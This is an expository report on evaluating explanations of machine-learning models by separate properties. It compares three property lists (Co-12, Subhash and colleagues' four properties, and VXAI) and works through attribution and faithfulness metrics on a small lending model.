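# Evaluating explanations of AI models by separate properties

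## Explanations, the three levels of evaluation, and the difference between a property and a metric

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A neural network may hold millions of learned numbers or far more, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network rejected one loan applicant and accepted another. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model, and often one input, and produce an explanation. There are dozens of these methods, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean full agreement.

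A common way to judge explanations of AI models is to score them separately on several properties that a good explanation should have, such as correctness (it is true of the model) or compactness (it is small). This makes any single claim about an explanation easier to check. It may also leave a researcher with scores that nobody knows how to compare, and the extent of this problem is the main open question about the approach.

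### What an explanation of a model is

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation, in terms people can understand, of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. Reasoning means how the model gets from a particular input to its output, functioning means its internal workings, and behaviour means what can be observed from outside. The definition is broad, and the field has not agreed on a narrower one. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) counts this lack of agreement among the field's basic problems.

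Four forms of explanation are common. Suppose a model scores loan applications between 0 and 1, the bank refuses any application that scores below 0.5, and one applicant scores 0.3.

- An *attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Starting from 0.6, the score of a typical applicant, income added 0.1, existing debts took off 0.25 and missed payments took off 0.15.
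- A *rationale* selects the important features without numbers: debts and missed payments.
- A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates the original. The rule "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income" would be one, if it reproduced most of the model's decisions.
- A *counterfactual* is the smallest change to the input that would have altered the outcome. With debts 4,000 lower, this applicant would have got the loan.

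The forms of explanation overlap. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME, a widely used method that switches pieces of the input on and off, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, with more weight on samples close to the original input. The fitted model is a surrogate, and its coefficients are an attribution. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats a rationale as a coarse attribution in which a feature either counts or does not. Nauta and colleagues sort explanations into 14 types by output format. They leave counterfactuals off the list because counterfactuals answer a different question while still taking one of the listed forms. An explanation's form matters because many evaluation procedures work on only one form.

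### Why looking at examples is not enough

The easiest way to judge an explanation is to look at it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, thought that most evaluation at the time relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They did not dismiss this. People have to understand explanations, so a method whose output seems reasonable to them has passed a first test. But Nauta and colleagues found that, of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing.

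Authors can pick the examples that came out well, but another problem would remain even if they chose examples at random. Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and reports pneumonia, and a heatmap, which colours each part of the image by its importance, highlights the hospital's label in the corner. The model may be relying on the label, having learned which hospital sends the sickest patients, in which case the model is bad and the explanation is good. Or the model may be relying on the lung, and the explanation method has produced an incorrect heatmap. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a viewer cannot tell which of these has happened.

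A sensible-looking heatmap is no more reliable. The model and the explanation method may both be sound, but the model may instead rely on the label while a faulty method happens to highlight the lung. This seems to be the worst case, because the viewer ends up trusting a flawed model.

Nauta and colleagues cite an example from Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that heatmaps for image classifiers can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and has no access to the classifier. Someone who sees the outline of a bird under the label "bird" will tend to accept it as the reason for the label. They are judging coherence, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already expect. Correctness is a separate property that evaluators have to test on the model.

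### The three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's answer to the reliance on intuition was a taxonomy of three levels, which much of the field still uses.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts use the explanations in a real task. For a system meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the experimenter tests whether doctors diagnose better with it, for example by catching more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, namely how well explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or work out how the input would have to change to get a different output. In *functionally grounded* evaluation, a computer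 scores the explanation on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features it contains, without human participants.

Each level costs less than the one before it but gives weaker evidence that an explanation is useful to anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the functional level most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or stand-in being used. They also allowed it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

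In practice, researchers have relied on it much more heavily than that. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, another name for correctness, and 11% included a user study.

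Saving money is not the only reason for this. Nauta and colleagues report from the literature that small changes of settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far too many for human studies, and that participants may prefer simple explanations close to their own expectations over ones that are truer to the model. Still, neglecting the upper levels is a problem. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, in which providing an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. That result is an average over many tasks and methods, so some explanations may still help, but a good score on a computational test is not enough to assume that an explanation is useful.

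The levels specify who or what judges an explanation, but not which quality to judge. This matters little in a hospital trial, where the doctors' error rate can serve as the measure. But when no people take part in the evaluation, someone has to decide what the computer should compute. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed identifying the qualities from a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and a measure in each cell of how well the method served the task. Statistical analysis of the table would then reveal the hidden dimensions of explanation quality. They expected the table to be expensive, and in the meantime offered some guesses about the dimensions, including the number of basic units in an explanation and whether people find those units meaningful.

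Nauta and colleagues compiled a list of twelve qualities that authors in the conceptual literature thought an explanation should have. Such lists are most useful at the functional level, where the gap is widest. Dembinsky and colleagues searched only for functionally grounded metrics and sorted those they found in 362 publications into 41 groups.

A property is not tied to a single level, though. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) treats the three levels as settings in which one might evaluate any of the properties it lists. Simulatability, roughly whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's output, has been evaluated at different levels. Doshi-Velez and Kim described forward simulation as an exercise for human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes simulatability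 in an automated framework, along with faithfulness, complexity and agreement with human annotations. The names are similar, but a good score rests on very different evidence in each case.

### Properties and metrics

A property is a quality stated in words, and a metric is a computable procedure meant to score it. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) calls the mapping from properties to metrics "neither unique nor exact".

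The deletion metric removes features from the input one after another, from the highest-ranked in an attribution to the lowest, and records the model's output after each removal. If the attribution has identified the features the model depends on, the output should fall quickly. Each removal is a perturbation, a deliberate change to an input to see how the output responds. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so the metric replaces each removed feature with a baseline value. Zero is a common choice; others are the average of the data, a random draw from the training set or, for images, a blurred copy.

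The choice of baseline can decide the result. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion metric with different baselines on more than 15 attribution methods, using one image classifier and over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline.

They also prove that the problem arises in a linear model, where each feature contributes its weight times its value. Setting a feature to zero removes that product, so methods that rank a linear model's features by the product score best. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value, so methods that report only the weight score best. Picard and colleagues found no safe choice among the usual baselines. Those that removed information well also produced images unlike the ones the model had learned from, so the output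 might fall more because the image was unusual than because the feature was missing.

Correctness metrics that don't follow the deletion recipe include scrambling the model's weights and checking that the explanation changes, and retraining the model without the supposedly important features and measuring how much worse it performs. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method may pass some of these tests and fail others, which leaves it unclear whether the method is "faithful".

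Closely related metrics can also disagree. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports that three metrics rank the same two models differently, although all three perturb the input and are supposed to measure faithfulness. The paper recommends reporting such disagreement and using a score to support claims only about the property measured and the procedure used. By that standard, no single metric is enough to support the claim that an explanation is correct.

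### A small model with two rival explanations

Definitions are easier to test on a model that one can work out by hand. Let a model have three features and the score

s(a, b, c) = 0.7·max(a, b) + 0.3·c

where max(a, b) is the larger of a and b. One may think of a and b as two documents, either of which proves an applicant's income, and of c as a clean repayment record. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), and deleting a feature sets it to 0, so the baseline value is 0 throughout. The model's whole behaviour under deletion fits in a small table.

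| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| c | 0.3 |
| a, or b, or both | 0.7 |
| c with a, or with b, or with both | 1 |

The first attribution, Q, gives each feature the drop in score when that feature alone is deleted. Covert and colleagues write this as the value of the full set minus the value of the set without feature i. Deleting a leaves the score at 1 because b can replace it, so a gets 0. The same holds for b. Deleting c lowers the score to 0.7, so Q = (0, 0, 0.30).

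The second, P, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Let the features arrive one at a time, credit each with what its arrival adds to the score, and average over all possible orders of arrival. Feature c always adds 0.3. Feature a adds 0.7 when it comes before b and nothing when it comes after, and since each happens in half of the orders, its average is 0.35. Feature b gets the same, which gives P = (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of features that have already arrived:

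φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in S are kept, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every S that does not contain i. For feature a, the sets are the empty set, {b}, {c} and {b, c}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The sum is 0.7/3 + 0 + 0.7/6 + 0 = 0.35, as before.

Neither attribution contains an arithmetic mistake. Sarpong and Commey give a smaller example of what they call disagreement without error. Their model multiplies two features, and the input is (1, 1). They use Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, because it is the only one that differs between the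 baseline and the input. These two attributions differ because the baseline changed. P and Q share a baseline but measure different things. P divides up the credit for the full score, while Q measures how much of the score would be lost if one feature were removed.

Correlated features are common in real data, and Covert and colleagues warn that deleting features one at a time can give near-zero attributions to a whole group of them, even when the group matters a great deal. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on forecasting, includes a test with two equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the target. Deleting the copies one at a time credited the pair with only about half of what they were worth together. In the small model, either feature can replace the other perfectly, so the pair gets no credit.

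## The main lists of properties and how they divide explanation quality

Neither P nor Q contains a mistake, so anyone who calls one of them the better explanation has to say in what respect. Lists of properties are attempts to name those respects in advance. The choice of list affects what researchers test and what they call the result.

Some earlier lists mixed different kinds of item. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) separated qualities of an explanation method, such as how many kinds of model it can handle, from qualities of a single explanation, such as how easily people understand it. But they also included the accuracy of predictions, which is not a quality of an explanation. Zhou and colleagues (2021) divided explanation quality into interpretability, which covers clarity, breadth and brevity, and fidelity, which covers completeness and soundness. Quantus, a software toolkit by Hedström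 and colleagues (2023), sorts its metrics into faithfulness, robustness, complexity, localisation, randomisation and "axiomatic". Dembinsky and colleagues point out that "axiomatic" describes how a metric works (it checks a formal rule) rather than which quality it scores.

Three larger lists, each made in a different way, now cover most of the ground.

### Co-12: twelve properties from the conceptual literature

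Nauta and colleagues called their list Co-12 because the names of its twelve properties all begin with "co". They merged different words for similar ideas and tried to cover as much as possible with little overlap. They wanted a profile of scores, which a developer could present as a radar chart or a consumer label, in response to papers that treat interpretability as something a model either has or lacks. They hoped that developers would eventually train models to score well on these properties.

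The properties fall into three groups.

- *Content*: correctness (is the explanation true of the model?), completeness (how much of the model does it cover?), consistency (do identical inputs get identical explanations?), continuity (do similar inputs get similar ones?), contrastivity, and covariate complexity (how complicated are the features in the explanation, and the relations between them?).
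- *Presentation*: compactness (how small is it?), composition and confidence.
- *User*: context, coherence (does it agree with what people know and expect?) and controllability.

Nauta and colleagues sorted the automated tests they found in 361 papers into 29 evaluation methods. Six of these methods mainly test correctness, while consistency, composition, confidence and controllability have one method each.

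Five of the twelve properties still need a definition. They get less attention than the others, but an explanation could be true and compact and still lack any one of them.

*Contrastivity* is how well an explanation distinguishes the outcome it explains from other outcomes. Nauta and colleagues cite the AI researcher Tim Miller, who argued that an explanation should account for why one event happened instead of another. One evaluation method is target sensitivity. For a photograph of a dog beside a car, the tester generates one heatmap for "dog" and another for "car", then measures the distance between them. A larger distance indicates better contrastivity.

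This test requires careful interpretation when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the small lending model's score for refusal is one minus its score for approval. The Shapley attribution for refusal is then P with the signs reversed, (−0.35, −0.35, −0.30). A heatmap that shows only magnitudes would look the same for both outcomes and fail the test, even though its magnitudes are correct.

*Composition* is how an explanation organises and formats its content, for example as a table, a tree or a paragraph. Researchers can compare formats by testing which one people understand best. The only automated method that Nauta and colleagues found is perceptual realism, which applies to explanations that contain generated images or text. For images, a standard score called the Fréchet Inception Distance measures how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. Perceptual realism covers only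 a small part of composition, because a realistic picture may still be a confusing way to present the information.

*Confidence* concerns whether an explanation includes a measure of certainty, and whether that measure is accurate. The measure can apply to the model's prediction or to the explanation itself. Only two papers in the sample tested this. In one, Schwab and Karlen built a method that attaches an uncertainty estimate to its importance scores. They masked features in examples kept out of training and checked how well the estimates correlated with the actual changes in the model's output. Some people doubt that such figures help, since people are poor at judging probabilities.

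*Context* is how well an explanation fits the needs and expertise of the person who receives it. Measuring it usually takes a user study, but an automated method called pragmatism can score counterfactuals by how difficult each feature is to change. A refused applicant may be able to lower their debts by 4,000 but cannot become ten years younger, so a counterfactual that requires the younger age has infinite difficulty, even if it is true of the model. Someone has to set these difficulties from their knowledge of applicants' lives, and the score's accuracy depends on that knowledge.

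*Controllability* is how far a user can steer, correct or otherwise interact with an explanation. The evaluation method, human feedback impact, measures how much the explanation improves after users give feedback. Two papers used this method, both on text explanations. Improvement meant a closer match to an expected text, which also tests coherence, so Nauta and colleagues list the method under both properties.

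### Four properties from formulas

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues included only properties that someone had expressed as a formula. They went through five years of papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, then followed the references and searched for the terms they found.

Subhash and colleagues complained that researchers used the same word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. What one paper called "robustness", another called "stability" or even "fidelity". They therefore rewrote the formulas in a common notation and grouped them by what each one measures. They hoped that developers could then use the properties to choose promising explanation methods before paying for studies with people. Almost all the formulas fell into four groups.

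- *Robustness* is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The group also includes changes to the model and to the settings of the explanation method.
- *Fidelity* is how well the explanation captures the model's real decision process. It covers both false positives (unimportant features that the explanation lists) and false negatives (important ones that it leaves out), so it takes in both correctness and completeness.
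- *Compactness* is how little mental effort the explanation demands. Subhash and colleagues chose effort over size for their definition, but they concede that the formulas come down to various notions of size.
- *Homogeneity* is whether explanations have the same quality for different inputs, and especially for different groups of people.

Subhash and colleagues thought it was a mistake for Nauta and colleagues to set fairness aside as a separate subject, and their real addition is homogeneity, which means that explanations are equally good for different groups. For example, a bank might use a surrogate that imitates its lending model well for most applicants but badly for a minority, who would then get worse explanations.

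Suppose the surrogate matches the model's decision for 96% of applicants in one group, 90% in another and 84% in a third. The groups are equally large, so overall agreement is 90%. Balagopalan and colleagues, whose metrics Subhash and colleagues adopt, measure the gap between groups in two ways. The maximum gap is the furthest any group falls below the overall figure, here 90 − 84 = 6 percentage points. The mean gap is the average difference between pairs of groups, here (6 + 6 + 12) / 3 = 8 points.

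A surrogate that agreed with the model for only 70% of each group would have a gap of zero on both. Homogeneity is a property of other properties, so a good score means little without knowing the level of the underlying quality. The name can also mislead, because Nauta and colleagues use "covariate homogeneity" for something unrelated, namely whether a feature in an explanation always stands for the same human concept, such as a bird's beak.

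Subhash and colleagues describe their work as unifying the twelve properties of Co-12 into four, which seems too generous because they dropped several instead of merging them. They reject coherence. As in the chest X-ray example, an implausible explanation may come from a faulty method or a faulty model. They argue that a faulty method is a failure of fidelity, and that if the model is faulty, the explanation is working as it should by exposing the problem. They mention uncertainty but do not develop it, since it has established measures. They leave presentation to user studies.

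### VXAI: seven properties and two further dimensions

Dembinsky and colleagues developed VXAI, a framework for the evaluation of explainable AI, to help people find and choose metrics. They searched three databases for surveys, most recently in January 2025, and used the surveys' references to find the papers that first proposed each metric. They kept 362 of 1,459 papers and merged the more than 400 metrics from those 362 into the 41 groups.

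To choose the properties, they compared earlier lists, including Co-12. They kept only qualities that belong to the explanation and not to the model, and that a computer can at least approximate. Two of the seven concern how people take in an explanation: parsimony, which is compactness under another name, and plausibility, which includes coherence. The other five are technical:

- fidelity, which again combines correctness and completeness
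- continuity
- consistency
- coverage, meaning whether the method can provide an explanation for every input and outcome
- efficiency, meaning how fast the method runs and how many kinds of model it works on

A metric may belong to more than one property, although 32 of the 41 groups belong to just one.

Dembinsky and colleagues also classify each metric by the types of explanation it can evaluate: attributions, explanations in terms of higher-level concepts, examples (including counterfactuals), surrogates and natural-language text. Many metrics work on only one or two of these types. Twenty-five groups of metrics apply to attributions, while the literature directly supports only two for text.

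The remaining dimension is how deeply a metric intervenes in the model or the data. There are five levels:

1. The metric examines only the explanation and the raw input, for example by counting features (13 groups).
2. It also observes the model, for example by comparing a surrogate's decisions with the model's (13 groups).
3. It changes the input, as the deletion metric does (7 groups).
4. It changes the model, by scrambling its weights or retraining it (6 groups).
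5. It requires a special set-up in which the right explanation is known, such as artificial data or a transparent model (2 groups).

A bank that has to defend a particular refusal can apply metrics from levels 1 to 3 to the explanation it sent. Metrics from levels 4 and 5 are better suited to comparing explanation methods in general, because they test a method on an altered model or in an artificial case. Two metrics of the same property can therefore support different claims. Neither of the other lists makes this distinction systematically.

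### Translating between the lists

The table matches entries across the lists by the question each property answers. The matches are approximate, and "none" means the list has no corresponding property.

| Question | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation true of the model? | correctness | fidelity | fidelity |
| How much of the model does it cover? | completeness | fidelity | fidelity |
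| Does the same case always get the same explanation? | consistency | robustness, in part | consistency |
| Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | continuity | robustness | continuity |
| Does it distinguish this outcome from others? | contrastivity | none | plausibility |
| Are its features simple and meaningful? | covariate complexity | compactness, in part | parsimony |
| Is it small? | compactness | compactness | parsimony |
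| Is its format clear? | composition | left to user studies | none |
| Does it include an accurate measure of certainty? | confidence | mentioned only | none |
| Does it fit the user's needs? | context | none | plausibility, in part |
| Does it agree with what people expect? | coherence | rejected | plausibility |
| Can the user influence it? | controllability | none | none |
| Is it equally good for different groups? | none | homogeneity | none |
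| Is there an explanation for every case? | completeness, in part | none | coverage |
| Is it quick to compute and widely applicable? | none | none | efficiency |

Lists that share a property name may define it differently. Nauta and colleagues' definition of consistency includes the requirement that two models with identical outputs should get identical explanations, at least when the explanation method uses only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues leave this requirement out because two models can reach the same output by different reasoning.

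### When one test changes property

The lists group tests differently as well as using different words, so a translation table is not enough. The data randomization check shows this. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it as a sanity check for heatmaps. The tester shuffles the labels in a copy of the training data, so that a picture of a dog may be labelled "car", and trains a second model on it. A large network can memorise such labels, but it learns nothing that carries over to new pictures. The tester then uses the same method to explain both models' outputs for the same new picture. If the two explanations look alike, the method is insensitive to what the model has learned about the link between pictures and labels.

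Nauta and colleagues count this as a test of contrastivity because shuffling changes what the model is trained to predict. Dembinsky and colleagues count it as fidelity. Subhash and colleagues put it under robustness because it measures how the explanation changes when the model changes.

The label-scrambling check seems to fit best under fidelity. An explanation that stays the same when the model has learned something different cannot be faithful to either model, and a tester can see this without comparing outcomes. Nauta and colleagues themselves place a very similar check by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the tester scrambles the model's weights, under correctness. Neither check fits well under robustness, because a robust explanation should barely change when the input changes slightly, whereas a good explanation should change a great deal when someone scrambles the weights or the labels.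 Subhash and colleagues note this reversal but keep both kinds of test under one heading, so a reader who sees only a "robustness" score would not know whether a large change was good or bad.

The disagreement over surrogates has larger consequences. A common test compares a surrogate's outputs with the model's on the same inputs. Subhash et al. and Dembinsky et al. count agreement between the two as fidelity. Nauta et al. count it as output-completeness, meaning how much of the model's output the explanation accounts for. They insist that it is not evidence of correctness, because a surrogate can give the same outputs for different reasons.

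In the small lending model, suppose that every applicant who supplies one proof of income also supplies the other, so that a and b are always equal in the bank's data. The surrogate 0.7·a + 0.3·c then matches the model's score for every applicant, even though it ignores b. Under two of the lists, the surrogate has perfect fidelity on this data. Under Co-12, it has perfect output-completeness, but its correctness is still an open question.

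Dembinsky and colleagues recognise the problem and have a separate group of metrics, called internal faithfulness, for testing whether a surrogate and its model rely on the same reasons. But this group still comes under fidelity, along with the metrics that compare outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues found 34 sources for these and three for metrics that compare reasons, so a researcher who reports high fidelity for a surrogate will usually mean that the outputs agree.

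Even a single list can link the same formula to two different properties. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed a neural network whose coefficients serve as its explanation, along with a formula that measures how unstable those coefficients are as the input changes. Subhash and colleagues present the formula as a measure of complexity, since a model with steady coefficients is close to a simple linear one. Later, when discussing trade-offs, they note that it actually measures sensitivity to the input.

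Comparing published results requires knowing which test each paper used, not just the name of the property. Two papers may both report fidelity when one measured it by deleting features and the other by comparing outputs. Other papers may report the same test under different names.

Researchers also test some properties far more than others. In Nauta and colleagues' sample of papers from 2014 to 2020, 73 papers that introduced an explanation method measured exactly one property, often coherence. In VXAI, 18 of the 41 groups of metrics target fidelity and only two target consistency. Dembinsky and colleagues caution, however, that one strong metric may capture a property better than many weak ones.

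### What would make one division better than another

A good list would contain measurable properties that overlap little, cover everything that matters about an explanation, and are useful to the people who read the results. None of the three lists is best in all four respects, partly because the aims conflict.

Coverage and measurability conflict most clearly. Co-12 includes much of what a user might care about, but some of its tests are weak. For example, a score for how realistic a generated image looks is little evidence of whether the explanation is clear. Dembinsky and colleagues left out controllability partly because the only way to measure it involved users, and composition because they saw no way to measure a format. A computer can therefore score every property on their list, but a bank that scored its explanations on all seven would still not know whether applicants could question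 or correct them. Subhash and colleagues' list has the same weakness to a greater degree, because they included only qualities that had a formula.

Overlap is harder to judge, because ten of Nauta and colleagues' 29 evaluation methods serve more than one property. The deletion metric suggests that properties can be distinct even when they share a method. If deleting the features that the explanation marks as important makes the output fall much faster than random deletions would, this is evidence of correctness. If the decision changes once all the important features are gone, the explanation is output-complete. The number of features deleted before the decision changes is a measure of compactness. Only data can show whether these scores vary independently in practice.

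A more useful test of whether two properties deserve separate names is whether an explanation could do well on one and badly on the other, and whether anyone would act differently on learning which. Correctness and completeness pass this test. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that marks a single relevant pixel, which may be correct but is probably far from complete, while a heatmap that marks the whole image is complete but probably incorrect. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that the two properties differ in concept, but merge them because they find them hard to measure separately, and because an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits a real reason or includes a false one.

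However, incomplete and incorrect explanations affect the person who receives them differently. Suppose the bank refused an applicant because of debts and missed payments, but told them only about the debts. They would work on a real problem but might still be refused. If the bank had instead blamed their postcode, which the model never used, they might move house without improving their chances. This is a good reason to keep correctness and completeness separate, even if current metrics often don't clearly distinguish them.

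An explanation method can also be consistent without being continuous. Some methods draw random samples and may give a different explanation each time they run on the same input. Fixing the random numbers makes such a method perfectly consistent, but its explanation might still change completely when an applicant's income rises by one euro.

The case for treating confidence as a separate property is weaker. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that a statement of certainty is extra information and therefore an explanation itself, which must be correct, compact and so on like any other. Nauta and colleagues' classification gives this some support, since it also lists their one test of confidence under correctness and completeness. Confidence remains distinct only in whether the explanation includes any statement of certainty, which a developer can check by looking at it.

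The most useful list depends on the reader. An engineer choosing a metric will probably get the most from VXAI, which specifies the types of explanation each metric accepts and whether it requires access to the model or changes to it. Subhash and colleagues are more helpful to a researcher who has chosen a property and must choose between formulas for it. For someone designing explanations for loan applicants, Co-12 is the best starting point because it is the only one of the three with separate headings for format, the applicant's needs and the chance to respond.

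## Correctness and completeness: whether an explanation is true of the model and leaves nothing out

Of the three lists, only Co-12 gives correctness and completeness separate headings. Nauta and colleagues say that a correct explanation contains "nothing but the truth" and a complete one contains "the whole truth".

The two parts of completeness are *output-completeness*, which came up with surrogates, and *reasoning-completeness*, which is how much of the model's internal process the explanation describes. A printout of every parameter and operation in a network would be fully reasoning-complete, but nobody could use it. Nauta and colleagues regard reasoning-completeness as a design choice made when picking a type of explanation, and they found that researchers often compare it only in words.

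For a loan applicant who acts on an explanation, false reasons do more harm than missing ones, but Subhash and colleagues point out that missing reasons may do more harm to other readers. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can use knowledge of the field to rule out false interactions, but would never learn of a real one that the explanation omitted. Separate scores for the two kinds of error would therefore be useful, if the available tests can distinguish them.

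### Scrambled models, transparent models and artificial data

Adebayo and colleagues' *model parameter randomization check* is a minimum test of correctness. It scrambles the model's weights, and an explanation that stays the same afterward cannot be correct. Nauta and colleagues recommend scrambling the weights several times, since the explanations before and after may be similar by chance.

Passing this check is necessary for correctness but far from sufficient. Suppose a tester swaps the weights in the small lending model, so that the score becomes 0.3·max(a, b) + 0.7·c. The Shapley attribution P changes from (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) to (0.15, 0.15, 0.70), and the single-deletion attribution Q from (0, 0, 0.30) to (0, 0, 0.70). Both pass, but so would a useless method that fed the weights into a random number generator and printed the result.

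In a *white-box check*, the tester runs the explanation method on a model whose reasoning anyone can read, such as a short list of rules, treating the model as opaque. The tester then compares the explanation with the model's actual reasoning. Because all of that reasoning is known, the comparison can reveal omissions as well as falsehoods. Nauta and colleagues list the check under both correctness and reasoning-completeness.

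But knowing a model's reasoning does not settle what a correct explanation of it would be. The small lending model is a white box with a one-line formula, yet the formula does not determine what number an explanation should give feature a. A tester who counts every feature in the formula as important will find that Q misses two of the three, while one who counts a feature only if the score would fall without it will find two false entries in P. The white-box check works best when the transparent model is so simple that both testers would agree on the correct explanation.

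The *controlled synthetic data check* extends the idea to opaque models. The tester invents a rule, generates data that follow it, trains a model on the data and checks whether explanations of the model point to the rule. Nauta and colleagues describe artificial flower images, made by Oramas and colleagues, in which only the colour of one part distinguishes the classes, so a correct heatmap should highlight that part. The check assumes that the model has learned the intended rule. Nearly perfect accuracy makes this assumption reasonable, and Nauta and colleagues advise testers to report the model's accuracy.

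When features are redundant, even a perfectly accurate model may not use every feature in the answer key. Suppose a tester generates loan data in which two proofs of income, a and b, always agree. A model can then decide every case correctly by reading only a, only b, or both. If it reads only a, an explanation that names a alone is correct and complete, but an answer key that lists both features would mark it as incomplete. Testers can avoid this problem by varying the features independently when they generate the data. The key still usually lists only which features count, not how the model combines them, so a match is evidence of only part of reasoning-completeness. Many published benchmarks instead use human annotations as the key, and these test coherence more than correctness.

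### Deleting features singly and in sequence

When there is no answer key, testers usually delete features and record how the output changes. The small model has only seven possible deletions. For each one, the table gives the drop in the score and the total that P and Q each assign to the deleted features.

| Features deleted | Drop in score | Total under P | Total under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
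| b | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| a and b | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| a and c | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| b and c | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The *single deletion* test uses the first three rows. As before, let v(S) be the score when the model keeps only the features in S, and let N be the full set of features. The effect of deleting feature i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

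and a correct attribution should be proportional to these effects. They are 0, 0 and 0.3, so Q has a correlation of +1 with them and P has a correlation of −1.

This result is weaker evidence against P than it seems. Q is defined as the list of single-deletion effects, so the test only repeats the calculation that produced Q. P gets the worst possible correlation because it gives a and b slightly more than c, and correlation does not depend on the size of that difference. Deleting a also lowers the score by 0.7 if b has already been deleted, but the test doesn't measure this because it never deletes b first.

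A similar test, *faithfulness correlation*, deletes many sets of features, all of the same size, and correlates the resulting drops with the total that the attribution assigns to each set. It is one of eight criteria that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. With sets of two, the drops in the small model are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. P's totals have a correlation of +1 with these drops and Q's have a correlation of −1, which is the reverse of the result for sets of one.

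*Incremental deletion*, the deletion metric from the start of the report, averages the scores that remain after each removal:

Del = (1/d) · Σ v(N without the top k features)

where d is the number of features and k runs from 1 to d. A low average is good. Its mirror image, *insertion*, starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order:

Ins = (1/d) · Σ v(the top k features)

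Here a high average is good. Testers working with images usually delete or restore a fixed percentage of the pixels at each step.

P ranks a and b ahead of c. Deleting in that order leaves scores of 1, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.43. Q ranks c first, and deleting in its order leaves scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0, which average 0.47. P therefore does slightly better. Nauta and colleagues advise comparing such results with a random order, which would average 0.49 here, so both attributions do better than chance.

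P also scores higher than Q on insertion, 0.80 against 0.77, but both are below the 0.82 average for a random order. The order a, c, b is best for insertion, at 0.90, because once one proof of income is present the other adds nothing, so the repayment record should come next. The same order is worst for deletion, at 0.57, because removing one proof has no effect until the other is removed too. So no ranking of these three features is best on both tests.

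### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues proposed *infidelity* in 2019. It treats an attribution as a set of predictions about the size of every drop. For a perturbation I, which is the amount subtracted from each feature, the attribution φ predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, the sum of each feature's number times the change in that feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

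INFD = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

In the small model, deleting a feature means subtracting 1 from it, so φ·I is the total in the table. P is wrong by 0.35 in four of the seven rows, so its infidelity is 4 × 0.35² / 7 = 0.07. Q is wrong by 0.7 in two rows, so its infidelity is 2 × 0.7² / 7 = 0.14. Lower infidelity is better, so P scores better than Q.

A tester who used only single deletions would get 0.08 for P and 0 for Q, and would conclude the opposite. The definition leaves the choice of perturbations open, so two papers can both report "infidelity" and rank the same attributions differently without either being wrong. A published score means little unless the paper also specifies the perturbations used.

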